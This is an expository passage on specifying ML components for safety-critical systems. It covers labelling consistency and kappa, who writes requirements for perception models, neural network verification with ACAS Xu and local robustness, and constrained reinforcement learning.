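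The instruction also contradicts itself. Its general rules prohibit labelling unclear objects, but its rules for boxes require labellers to use an "unsure" category, which is missing from the list of categories. The section on edge cases contains no rules. The published definitions group mopeds with motorcycles, but the labellers' instruction groups them with Segways. *Mixed Signals* describes its quality control as rigorous, so indifference alone does not explain these gaps.

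### What agreement between labellers can show

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports that one participant in Habibullah and colleagues' group interviews said hundreds of labellers had interpreted the specifications differently. As a result, the same type of object had one class in one image and another in the next. Participants in a later workshop ranked consistency as the most pressing problem with labels, although the percentages imply that it received only five of 31 votes, while three other topics received four each.

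Teams often measure consistency by giving the same images to two labellers. Suppose two people judge 100 figures:

| | B: pedestrian | B: not a pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: not a pedestrian | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 figures, so their observed agreement *p*ₒ is 80%. But they would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. Each calls half the figures pedestrians, so two people guessing at that rate would both say "pedestrian" for 25% of the figures and both say "not a pedestrian" for another 25%. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is therefore 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 50% the labellers achieve:

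κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the two labellers agree that two figures are pedestrians and 78 are not, but disagree on the remaining 20, with each calling 10 of them pedestrians. They still agree on 80%, but each now calls only 12 figures pedestrians, so chance agreement is 0.12² + 0.88² = 78.9%, and kappa is about 0.05. Of the 22 figures that at least one labeller calls a pedestrian, they agree on only two.

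Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 between the researchers who coded the interviews, and in the companion paper they say that this corresponds to 80% agreement. With two equally common answers, as in the table, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement, so it is unclear whether they measured kappa or percentage agreement.

High agreement also does not show that the instruction is right for safety. If the instruction is to mark only people on foot, two careful labellers may both leave out every wheelchair user. Their agreement is then perfect (a kappa of 1), but a detector trained on their labels learns to treat wheelchair users as background. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of how research papers describe their labelling, notes that when definitions are unclear, measures of agreement cannot reveal a misunderstanding that all the labellers share.

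A team can even raise kappa by making its data worse. If it tells the two labellers in the table to skip doubtful figures, and they skip the 20 they disagreed on, kappa rises from 0.6 to 1, but the hardest cases disappear from both the training and the test data. The team would learn more by examining those 20 figures to find which cases its instruction leaves open.

### Are unambiguous instructions impossible?

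A quality expert with 18 years of experience told Saeeda and colleagues that unambiguous annotation requirements are impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". This is true of some images. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) identifies distant figures, poor light and people partly hidden in crowds as common sources of disagreement about pedestrians. Annotators cannot use a definition of a pedestrian to determine whether a dark shape 70 metres away is a person.

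But the expert's claim does not cover a construction worker in plain view, because everyone can see what the image shows and only the required label is undecided. A rule can settle the label. For example, *nuScenes* (2020), a public driving dataset, counts construction workers as pedestrians in its detection benchmark.

A clear rule may still be a poor one for safety. The *nuScenes* dataset has labels for people in wheelchairs, but its benchmark has no class for them. Its makers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels. These criteria are reasonable for comparing detectors but unrelated to how badly a car could hurt someone. ASAM, which publishes standards for driving simulation, used to list wheelchairs as pedestrians in its *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* but now tells users to treat them as vehicles.

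In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose a template in which each rule includes a reason. In their example for an emergency brake, labellers mark a person in a wheelchair as a rider, like someone on a bicycle, but add an extra label because wheelchairs are slower. They ignore a person's reflection in a shop window because it could cause false braking. If something hides part of a pedestrian, they draw the box around the estimated whole body, including the feet, because the software predicts a person's path from where they touch the ground.

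Waymo's *Perception* dataset uses the opposite rule for its camera images, where boxes cover only the visible parts of objects. Both rules are clear, but a team has to know which one its software assumes. Suppose a parked car hides the lower half of a person 15 metres away. If the box covers only the visible half, software that estimates distance from the height of a whole person will place them 30 metres away.

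Mixing the rules also distorts test results. If 40% of a person's height is visible, a box around that part covers only 40% of the full-body box. SMIRK's tests require an overlap of at least half, so under the full-body rule they would count the smaller box as both a missed pedestrian and a false report, even though the detector had found the person. Badly placed boxes are common. Penquitt and colleagues counted 2,174 such boxes among the larger, clearer objects in KITTI, more than twice the number of missing objects.

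Labelling instructions can still specify what to do with a shape that nobody can identify. An interviewee in Heyn and colleagues' study asked whether it is better to mark such an object as unclear, since being wrong may be worse than being unsure. The answer depends on the hazards. Marking doubtful shapes as pedestrians tends to make the detector cause more ghost braking, while leaving them unmarked tends to make it miss more people. Penquitt and colleagues instead record how the labellers' answers were divided. This preserves the doubt, but someone still has to decide how confident the detector must be before the car brakes.

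Experts can also settle cases one by one. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a test of driving decisions, three people listed the acceptable actions in each of 1,768 scenes. Their lists were identical for 78.5% of the scenes, and the team adjudicated the other 380. The measure was strict, since one extra action counted as disagreement, but the result suggests a project may have to make hundreds of such decisions.

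A stronger objection is that nobody can write a rule for a situation they have not thought of. The quality expert said that trying to define edge cases only uncovers more exceptions, and another interviewee complained about 140-page instructions. A broad rule can help with both problems. For an emergency brake, "label every person who is not inside a vehicle" would cover construction workers, scooter riders, wheelchair users and anyone else nobody had thought to list. The rule would not separate fast road users from slow ones, a distinction Peng and colleagues need for predicting paths. Each further distinction creates new borderline cases, so a team should have a reason for every class it adds.

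No one yet knows how much explicit rules help in practice. Peng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the interview studies, compared their template with the 18 error types and concluded that it addresses at least one cause of each. They had not yet tried the template in a working labelling project.

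## Who is supposed to write the specification?

Someone has to decide whether a detector must report wheelchair users and how often it may miss a person in fog. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, for 30 to 60 minutes each, to find out how companies divide such work. The organisations ranged from startups to big technology companies (six of the 28), and every participant worked on a product that was in use or intended for use.

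Of the 45 participants, 23 worked mainly on ML, nine on software engineering and five in management. Where possible, the researchers interviewed several people from the same organisation separately. They drew a diagram of each organisation's teams, marked where problems arose, and compared the results with 61 earlier papers. They then sent a draft to the participants, and the ten who replied all generally agreed with it.

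### Model first or product first

An ML product consists of a model and the software around it, and different teams often build the two. Nahar and colleagues found three orders of work:

| Order of work | Organisations | How the requirements come about |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 13 | The model team starts, and the product's requirements follow from what the model can do. |
| Product first | 13 | The product team starts, often with an existing product, and derives requirements on the model. |
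| Parallel | 2 | Both teams work at the same time. |

One model-first organisation was building a health product for a government client with a team of eight, only one of them a data scientist. A participant there said "there isn't always an actual spec" of the data or of what the client wanted the model to do.

Safety engineers expect to work out from the safety goal how many pedestrians the detector may miss. In model-first work, the product team starts with the finished model's miss rate and has to make the rest of the car safe enough. This can work, because the team can add a radar or lower the top speed. But Nahar and colleagues observed that a separate product team usually joins late and has little bargaining power, so it may be unable to reject a model too poor to compensate for.

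Product-first work is closer to the V-model. In one organisation, a small team developing a quality-control tool for its own production process hired four data scientists from another company to build the model. The product team set the requirements and supplied the data. A member of the model team said of the choice of data, "I had no say on that." At another product-first organisation, the model team received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows.

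Managers who do not consult the model team may also promise the impossible. One participant recalled a project manager who wanted to claim that the product had no false positives. The participant's reaction was "that's not gonna work". A pedestrian detector could guarantee no false positives only by never reporting anyone. Testing could not confirm the claim either. A detector that makes no false reports in 3,000 independent images could still make one about every 100 seconds at ten images per second.

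The two organisations that worked in parallel reported fewer problems, because their data scientists helped negotiate the product's requirements and could rule out unrealistic ones early. Nahar and colleagues cite only one participant for this, so the evidence is weak.

It is also unclear how much the order of work matters. Nahar and colleagues present the promise of no false positives as a problem especially in product-first work. Their example of unclear requirements in a product-first team comes from a participant who did not know where the model would be used. However, their own list classes both organisations as model-first. The five participants they cite for sparse requirements all worked at model-first organisations, while four of the six they cite for changing requirements worked at product-first ones. The order may affect whether a model team gets too few requirements or unstable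 ones, but neither order reliably produces clear ones.

### What model teams are asked for

Model teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Nahar and colleagues cite 15 participants who had to meet security or privacy requirements, usually imposed by the data's owner or the law. Three had received limits on response time, two had received fairness requirements, and one had received a memory limit. The participant with the memory limit had also received requirements on response time and fairness. Nine others said that fairness was not yet a concern.

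A requirement probably reaches the model team when someone outside the team has both a reason to insist on it and the power to do so. An owner of confidential data has both. Accuracy needs no outside advocate because data scientists measure it anyway. Nahar and colleagues do not include safety among the qualities they discuss, but they studied collaboration in general and did not select safety-critical products. Their results suggest that a safety requirement would also need an advocate with power over the model team.

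Without such requirements, eight participants had difficulty deciding whether a model was good enough and their work was finished. Five said or implied that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model evaluated for accuracy, and that testing the whole product was not their job. In five other organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole product or improvised the tests. Nahar and colleagues do not cite an organisation where each team left this testing to the other, but that could easily happen, and then nobody would check the safety goal.

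The teams also used the same words differently. Data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time. A software engineer who asks for better performance from an emergency brake could get a more accurate but slower detector.

### Who does the work in practice

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who build systems with ML components, which estimated how often each profession writes the requirements. Between January and April 2022, 276 people responded. The 188 who completed the questionnaire came from 25 countries, and the researchers analysed only their responses. About 170 answered each of the questions below, and they could choose several answers.

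| Question | Some of the answers |
|---|---|
| Who handles the requirements? | Project leads 56%, data scientists 55%, business analysts 30%, requirements engineers 11% |
| How do teams document them? | Notebooks 37%, user stories 36%, requirements lists 30%, not at all 17% |
| What is most difficult? | Managing customers' expectations 67%, aligning requirements with data 57%, resolving conflicts 39%, managing changes 36%, selecting metrics 34% |

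Data scientists often write code, run it and keep notes on the results in an interactive document called a notebook. A notebook is convenient for experiments but a poor place for a safety requirement, because the person who trains the model can change the target in the same file, and a safety engineer may never open it.

In a separate question, respondents described their main problems in their own words. They often mentioned a poor understanding of the problem and the business, unclear goals, unavailable customers or experts, and too little time to work on requirements.

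The percentages are less certain than the paper suggests. Alves and colleagues print 95% confidence intervals about half a percentage point wide, which is far too narrow for 170 answers. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the answers, and the intervals appear to describe the average of those resamples rather than the uncertainty in the survey itself. The usual formula for a share *p* among *n* random respondents gives a margin of

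1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 √(0.56 × 0.44/170) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points either way. The survey therefore cannot show whether project leads or data scientists handle requirements more often. Requirements engineers, at 11% with a margin of about 5 points, are clearly behind both.

Even these margins assume a random sample, but Alves and colleagues sent the survey to partner companies and shared it on social media. Data scientists were the largest group, and they may have been more aware of their own work on requirements than of other people's. Only two of the 188 respondents called themselves requirements engineers, and safety engineer is not among the roles the paper discusses.

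No newer survey of this kind seems to exist. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) covers more stages of development but appears to use the same survey, since it describes the same design and analysis. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of an ML project in the public sector, still cites the 188 responses as evidence of who does this work. The best available figures are therefore from early 2022.

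### Two professions on one project

*Clash of Requirements* (Sporsem, Ulfsnes and colleagues, 2025) follows an image recognition project at a maritime company, called Marcomp in the paper, where data scientists and user experience designers both worked on the requirements. The data scientists concentrated on the model's accuracy and expected users to adapt to its constraints. The designers, who plan how people will use a product, started from the users' work and questioned whether the system met users' needs at all.

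The data scientists and designers both worked in repeated rounds of trial and improvement, but the data scientists used each round to improve the model, while the designers used it to make the product more useful. Management was also pushing for AI. The finished system made administration more efficient but disrupted the users' work.

This is one project, described in a short paper, and the conflict was about usefulness rather than safety. But it shows that an accurate model can fail to meet its users' needs when nobody reconciles the two sets of requirements. A safety engineer, who also judges a model by its effects outside the dataset, could have a similar dispute with the data scientists.

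The designers' position at Marcomp was probably not unusual. In *Understanding Collaborative Practices and Tools of Professional UX Practitioners in Software Organizations* (2023), 58 designers and user researchers described their work on ML projects. In other projects, design came before the technical work, but in ML projects the model often came first. Some participants complained that ML practitioners saw design "as a service, not a partner". Designers who join after the model exists can comment on its requirements but have little chance to set them, and the same would apply to safety engineers.

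### When several companies share the work

A carmaker may buy a perception system from a supplier, which may pay another firm to label the images. The Swedish group interviews on perception systems included people from three carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company. In their paper on data and labelling, Heyn and colleagues conclude that conventional supply chains and purchasing policies make it harder for companies to develop such software together.

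In a conventional purchase, the carmaker specifies a part, the supplier agrees to a price, and the carmaker checks the delivered part against the specification. The specification must therefore be nearly complete when the companies sign the contract. Nobody can promise an ML component's accuracy before training, so a contract that fixes the requirements early may get them wrong. If the contract leaves them open, neither company is clearly responsible for completing them. Heyn and colleagues recommend new kinds of contract that make the work transparent and have the companies share responsibility for it.

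*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* also attributes unwritten requirements to contracts, third-party infrastructure and the lack of a management sponsor. It suggests that industrial projects rarely face such institutional causes, but the Swedish interviews indicate that carmakers face at least the contractual one.

Agreements about data can be even looser. Nahar and colleagues found that model teams often explained their needs to outside data collectors and labellers orally, without clear documentation. One participant gave several labelling companies the same specification and got widely different labels because it was not clear enough. Because contracts for conventional software components are well established, the researchers were surprised to find so little in writing, even where a model team had hired a dedicated data team.

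Supplier secrecy adds another problem. In the study of training data and runtime monitors, Heyn and colleagues interviewed a test engineer working on automatic driving who could see only the system's inputs and outputs. If the car behaved wrongly, the engineer could not tell whether it had misclassified an object, planned badly or failed to carry out the plan. Asked why the model was a black box, the engineer said, "That's because we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us".

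Four of the ten interviewees described ML models as black boxes, but the paper quotes only this one on supplier secrecy. Even if a supplier disclosed every parameter of a neural network, the carmaker would still find it hard to predict which pedestrians the network will miss. The carmaker would benefit more from knowing which conditions the training data covered, how the detector performed in each, and which failures the supplier already knew about.

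The carmaker can write a requirement even if the supplier keeps the detector's workings secret, for example "Report a pedestrian within 50 metres in at least one of any five consecutive images". However, the carmaker cannot easily judge whether the supplier can meet the requirement, or trace a failure to its cause. The supplier knows more about what the detector can do, but may not know the car's braking distance or what other sensors the car has, which affect what the detector needs to do.

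### Do safety engineers and data scientists disagree?

A safety engineer might want a guarantee when a data scientist can offer only a percentage, but none of the studies described so far reports interviewing both about the same project, bringing them together, or studying what they wrote to each other. Researchers would have to do at least one of these to observe the disagreement.

Vogelsang and Borg left engineers of safety-critical systems for a later study. Nahar and colleagues list no safety engineers among their 45 participants, although they list four as "other". None of the 16 people Saeeda and Abraham interviewed about requirements debt has "safety" in their job title. The Swedish group interview study included one system safety engineer, but the researchers interviewed that person alone, so the group discussions could not reveal a disagreement between the safety engineer and data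 scientists.

The interviewees in the study of training data and runtime monitors included two specialists in functional safety, a data scientist and an ML model developer. In the published results, the safety manager asks of a model's confidence, "But what can actually go wrong here?" The test engineer asks which score is needed to be sure of a correct classification. The manager's question has to be answered first, because the required score depends on the consequences of an error. But the two were interviewed separately, and each could accept the other's question. The results do not quote the data scientist or the model developer.

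Job titles also predict opinions less well than one might expect. The interviewee who objected most clearly to relying on a runtime monitor alone for safety was a function developer, who said safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

There is better evidence that the two professions know little about each other's work. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), researchers introduced ML practitioners, most of them from large multinational technology companies, to two methods that safety engineers use to analyse failures and hazards. None of the practitioners had expertise in safety engineering. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports the reverse gap in a survey of 49 people who worked mainly in the car and aerospace industries. None considered themselves an ML expert, 25 had only a basic awareness of ML, and eight had no knowledge of it. These figures are old,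 and many people now in those jobs will know more. Such a gap could lead the two sides to disagree, but also to agree on a requirement that each understands differently.

Safety specialists may be rare in these studies because they are hard to recruit. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), researchers approached 37 people, most or all of them existing contacts, and had spoken to eight, including the safety lead of a large self-driving car company. They had expected more, and suspect that people hesitate to discuss known risks because doing so could expose them or their employers to liability. Two participants asked to see the questions beforehand so they could get approval to answer.

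One larger interview study, by Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023) in the *Journal of Safety Research*, does focus on safety. They interviewed leading experts from regulators and industry about automated driving systems that use ML to change their own driving behaviour while in service. The experts strongly supported requiring developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. They also wanted the companies that operate the cars to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use.

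These answers assign duties to companies but leave open who within the developer should write the requirements for a learned component. The experts also strongly supported allowing the system to change within boundaries that a regulator has approved in advance, but they disagreed about whether a human should oversee each change. Ballingall and colleagues found that such boundaries could be difficult to state clearly and that regulators could struggle to acquire the necessary knowledge. An approved boundary is a kind of specification, so under this proposal the regulator would share the problem of specifying the system.

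Researchers have documented data scientists disagreeing with software engineers, product managers and designers. No study has yet directly observed data scientists disagreeing with safety engineers, so that conflict is plausible but inferred. Companies should be careful about reorganising their teams to resolve it.

### The case for each candidate

Safety engineers have the strongest claim to decide what a requirement must achieve. They know the hazards, how much of the tolerated risk other parts of the system already use up, and what evidence a certifier will expect. But they may not know which failures are typical of a neural network or what miss rate is achievable, so they could demand the impossible or accept a score that hides the dangerous cases. *What's my role?* (2024) argues that companies should set out the tasks and possible liability of everyone involved, including safety engineers,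 early in a system's life. Otherwise, the person operating the system when it fails may take all the blame.

Data scientists know the data, the metrics and the limits of the model, and they already make many specification decisions, including which performance measure to use. But they often lack context. Several of Nahar and colleagues' participants had to work out the purpose of the whole product themselves before they could identify the requirements on its model. A data scientist who also sets the threshold the model must meet is judging their own work, and will be tempted to choose one that the current model already passes.

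Requirements engineers specialise in finding out what different people need, noticing contradictions and recording which requirement follows from which. Vogelsang and Borg argue that it is their job to relate the data scientists' methods to the customer's needs and context. This division of labour is reasonable, but Vogelsang and Borg had not yet asked any requirements engineers about it, and the survey suggests that few ML projects involve one. A requirements engineer also needs to know enough about ML to see that "93% accuracy" doesn't specify which 7% of outputs may be wrong, and needs enough authority to stop a project until someone has specified this.

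Product owners decide what a product should do and which features to build first. They can drop a feature, pay for another sensor or restrict the car to motorways, which the other three usually cannot do on their own. But they are under pressure to release the product, and those who don't understand ML may make promises they can't keep, such as no false positives.

Research on requirements for ML often omits the safety engineer. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning: A Review and Reflection*, selected 163 papers and summarised the concerns of business experts, requirements engineers, software engineers, domain experts and data scientists. A domain expert could be a safety engineer, but the review describes the role as explaining how the process or machine works. The omission is understandable because the review was not specifically about safety,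 but a company that used its list of roles to staff a car project would leave out the person who analyses the hazards.

A single requirement on a pedestrian detector draws on knowledge that none of the four candidates has alone:

| What the team needs to know | Who is best placed to know it |
|---|---|
| The tolerated rate of injuries | Product owner, with management and regulators |
| How much of that rate the detector may use up | Safety engineer |
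| The distance within which a miss is dangerous | Engineers who design the braking system |
| The roads, speeds and weather to cover | Product owner |
| Who counts as a pedestrian | Safety engineer, with the people who write the labelling instructions |
| The achievable miss rate and the data needed to reach it | Data scientist |

The National Academies committee describes a similar dependence. Designers can train a component on growing amounts of data, plot its accuracy, and use this learning curve to estimate how much data a given accuracy would require. But the committee says the accuracy target should also reflect the cost of collecting the data, the errors that remain, and the cost and complexity of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. A data scientist can draw the curve but usually cannot tell, for example, how much an additional radar would cost or how much risk it would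 remove.

McDermid and Jia, of the University of York, propose dividing the work into three layers: the safety of the whole system, the safety of the ML component, and conventional safety-critical software engineering. They intend the layers to give safety engineers and ML specialists a structure for working together. The requirements on the model therefore fit naturally in the middle layer, and both professions have to understand them.

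Sharing the work is sensible, but the requirement may again go unwritten if nobody is responsible for it. The safety engineer is probably the best person to be responsible for a safety limit and the reasons behind it. The data scientist should be able to object that the limit is unachievable, and the product owner should then have to change the product or restrict where it operates. This keeps the person who trains the model from also deciding how safe it must be. In a company without a safety engineer, a requirements engineer could do the job with outside help on the hazards.

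No study has tested this arrangement against others. In *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024), Busquim, Araújo and colleagues asked five data scientists and two software engineers to judge six recommendations taken from earlier studies, including Nahar and colleagues'. The recommendations included clear responsibilities and joint work on requirements. Participants gave examples of how such measures could help, but they did not try them out.

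The National Academies committee also wants a separate team to verify the finished system and write its own requirements for the test data. It recommends that several teams develop requirements independently, and considers good agreement between them an important sign that the requirements are valid. Two teams with the same training may still overlook the same hazard, as two labellers can both leave out wheelchair users, so it would help if one team included safety engineers and the other data scientists. If only one team asks for images of people lying on the road, the company can consider whether it needs them while there is still time to collect them. Researchers could also compare the two lists to see where the professions disagree.

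## What does formal verification need that practitioners cannot supply?

A company that has settled who writes the specification must still show that the component meets it. Proving this for every allowed input, rather than testing a sample, requires a precondition *P* on the inputs and a postcondition *Q* on the outputs.

Let *f* be the trained network, which turns a list of numbers *x* into another list *f*(*x*). The problem, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, is to prove that

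for every *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*f*(*x*)),

or to find a counterexample, an input that satisfies *P* but whose output violates *Q*.

Programs for this task are called verifiers or solvers. The most successful ones calculate limits on the output from the limits on the input, layer by layer. If the result is too wide to settle the question, they split the inputs into smaller regions and try again. Take a tiny network with one input between 0 and 1 and the output

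*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5),

and let *Q* be that *y* is at most 0.8. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so this rough calculation shows only that *y* lies between −0.5 and 1, which proves nothing. After splits at 0.5 and 0.75, the limits on *y* are 0 to 0.5 in the lowest region and 0.25 to 0.75 in the other two. The property therefore holds for all the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. Real verifiers calculate tighter limits, but they too need someone to supply *P* and *Q*.

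### An aircraft network with inputs in feet and radians

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu as the oldest benchmark for such verifiers. It consists of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Each network's five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

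The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software were able to write properties for it. In the wording of *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" will not be minimal. The network must not advise that there is no conflict. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2017, expressed the precondition as limits on the five inputs:

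| Input | Range in Property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder from straight ahead | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4° to either side) |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | 3.10 to 3.14 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
| Aircraft's speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

An aviation engineer can picture, measure and dispute each of these quantities. For example, two aircraft flying head-on at these speeds approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so at the same altitude any turn would come too late. Property 3 therefore rules out one absurd output, but a network could satisfy it and still give useless advice ten seconds earlier. Because the quantities are in physical units, the team can see that it needs further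 properties for the earlier stages.

Even with such clear inputs, a formula can differ from what its writer meant. Brix and colleagues describe a property under which neither a strong left nor a strong right turn should be considered the worst option when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Their formula requires that neither turn have the lowest score, which matches the description only if a low score marks a bad option. But ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, so the formula would forbid a strong turn away from an oncoming aircraft. A verifier can check this formula as easily as the intended one, so a person has to notice the difference.

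Engineers have written properties for other networks whose inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict an aircraft component's remaining life from sensor readings. One kind of property requires the prediction to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. Another requires the prediction to move in the right direction as the readings change.

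### Local robustness, the usual property for images

A pedestrian detector's precondition would have to be a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019) already noted in *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* that the work by Katz and colleagues had a well-defined safety specification but image recognition did not. They called stability, the requirement that a small change in the input produce a negligible change in the output, "a partial substitute" for a full specification.

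Local robustness is the usual form of this idea. It starts from one image *x̂* with a known label *t*, such as "pedestrian", and requires that

for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x̂*‖∞ ≤ ε: the network gives *x* the label *t*.

The expression ‖*x* − *x̂*‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value, so *P* covers all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. *Q* is the condition that the label stays the same.

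Local robustness became popular partly because it addresses a real weakness. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make accurate networks give wrong answers, and a car with such a network might fail to recognise a pedestrian. Local robustness is also easy to specify, because a team needs only a labelled image and a value for ε and does not have to define what a pedestrian is.

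A single proof of this kind covers a huge number of images, all of which would look like the original to a person. An image of 752 by 480 pixels has 1,082,880 values. If each value may stay the same or rise or fall by one brightness level, there are about 3 to the power of 1,082,880 possible images, a number with more than half a million digits.

However, the property does not cover the changes that matter most on a road, such as a person moving. A limit on each pixel value that is large enough to allow the movement can also allow the person to disappear. Suppose a person in a dark coat, with a pixel value of 30, stands in front of a pale wall with a value of 200. If the person moves one pixel to the side, the values along the edge of the coat change by 170, so ε must be at least 170 to cover the movement. But with ε = 170, *P* also includes the image in which every coat pixel has turned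 into wall, and the property then requires the network to report a pedestrian where there is none.

Local robustness also assumes the label *t* is correct. If the labelling instructions leave out wheelchair users, a verifier can prove that the network robustly treats a wheelchair user as background. The property covers only one image at a time, so it does not limit how many images in a row the detector may get wrong.

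Networks often fail even this limited property. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for three traffic sign networks, two of which correctly classify over 95% of German test images. The benchmark has 45 instances, each a combination of a network, an image and a value of ε. No verifier proved the property for any of them, and the best one found counterexamples for 36.

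Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but robustness can still be hard to achieve. One of the competition's networks sorts images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes and classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. A verifier could prove it both correct and robust on only 66.0% of them, when pixel values could change by at most 2 levels out of 255. An image of 752 by 480 pixels has about 350 times as many pixels.

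### Realistic images and the embedding gap

A useful precondition would cover the images the camera will deliver and leave out random noise. Cordeiro and colleagues call this set the data manifold and point out that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. The most common approach is to approximate it by small regions around each training image, as local robustness does.

This makes the proof depend on which images the team collected. If the data show only 22 people in fog, as in the test by Herd and colleagues, the proof covers at most 22 small regions of foggy images. Even if the team proves robustness around every image it has, the proof will almost never cover a new image from a moving car, because each of the new image's million values would have to be within ε of the corresponding value in a collected image.

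A proof also does not cover inputs outside *P*, so the system needs a runtime monitor to detect them. The monitor for ACAS Xu can compare five numbers with their limits, but a monitor for images needs the same missing definition of a realistic image. SMIRK's monitor had to estimate that definition from the training data, and it often rejected the road worker.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related problem, the embedding gap. Engineers want to prove something about pedestrians and cars, but a verifier works on lists of numbers. An embedding function *e* turns a situation in the world into the network's input, and another function *u* turns the output back into something meaningful. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof into three steps:

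| What must be proved | ACAS Xu | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| The network *f* has a property stated in numbers. | Property 3 holds for the scaled inputs. | The label is robust around an image. |
| This gives *f*, together with *e* and *u*, a property stated in terms of the world. | *e* rescales feet, radians and speeds. | *e* covers light, clothing, weather, lens and sensor. |
| This gives the whole system the property the engineers want. | The advisories keep the aircraft apart. | The car brakes in time. |

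A neural network verifier carries out only the first step. The third step reverses the derivation from safety goal to component. Cordeiro and colleagues' examples of *e* are simple operations, such as normalising or resizing an input. The camera is a much harder case, because nobody can write down how every possible pedestrian will appear in its pixels.

If a team had a formula for *e*, it could define *P* as all images that *e* produces from scenes with a pedestrian. Some of the competition's benchmarks approximate this. MetaRoom uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how the image changes when a robot's camera moves or turns. Verifiers proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 instances and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car at 70 km/h moves almost two metres between images if its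 camera takes ten per second.

In another benchmark, a trained generator produces road images from five numbers. One sets the distance to a vehicle ahead, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the true value. The two best verifiers proved 8 of 21 instances and refuted 12. Stating the property in metres is a real advance on stating it in pixel values. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that four numbers capture everything that matters about a road.

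### Controllers that learn by trial and reward

A controller trained by reinforcement learning does not need labelled examples. At each step *t* it observes a state *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward *r*. Training adjusts its policy π, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost *c* for dangerous behaviour and a limit *d*:

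maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] over π, subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*.

Here E is the average over all the ways a run may turn out, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later steps less weight. Before training can start, someone has to supply:

- the cost function *c*, which determines what counts as dangerous and how dangerous it is;
- the limit *d*, the amount of expected cost that is acceptable;
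- the state description *s*, which must contain what the controller needs to know to avoid the danger;
- a model of the environment, if the method blocks unsafe actions before the controller can take them.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) shows where some of these can come from. Its method, AMLAS-RL, adapts the AMLAS guidance to reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a simulated vehicle must deliver goods before its energy runs out while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones.

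Imrie and colleagues based the requirements on domain knowledge and a hazard and operability study, a structured search for ways in which a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. They found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and that a collision would endanger the people who recover the vehicle. They required the vehicle to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, to spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and to collide in at most 10% of missions. They explain the 20-step limit by the risk to the goods, but do not derive the two percentages from a tolerated rate of harm.

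Requirements are easier to derive here than for a pedestrian detector. The controller drives the whole vehicle, so the vehicle's requirements also apply to the controller, and the team did not have to translate them. Imrie and colleagues add that the difficulty depends on how much of the system the learned component controls.

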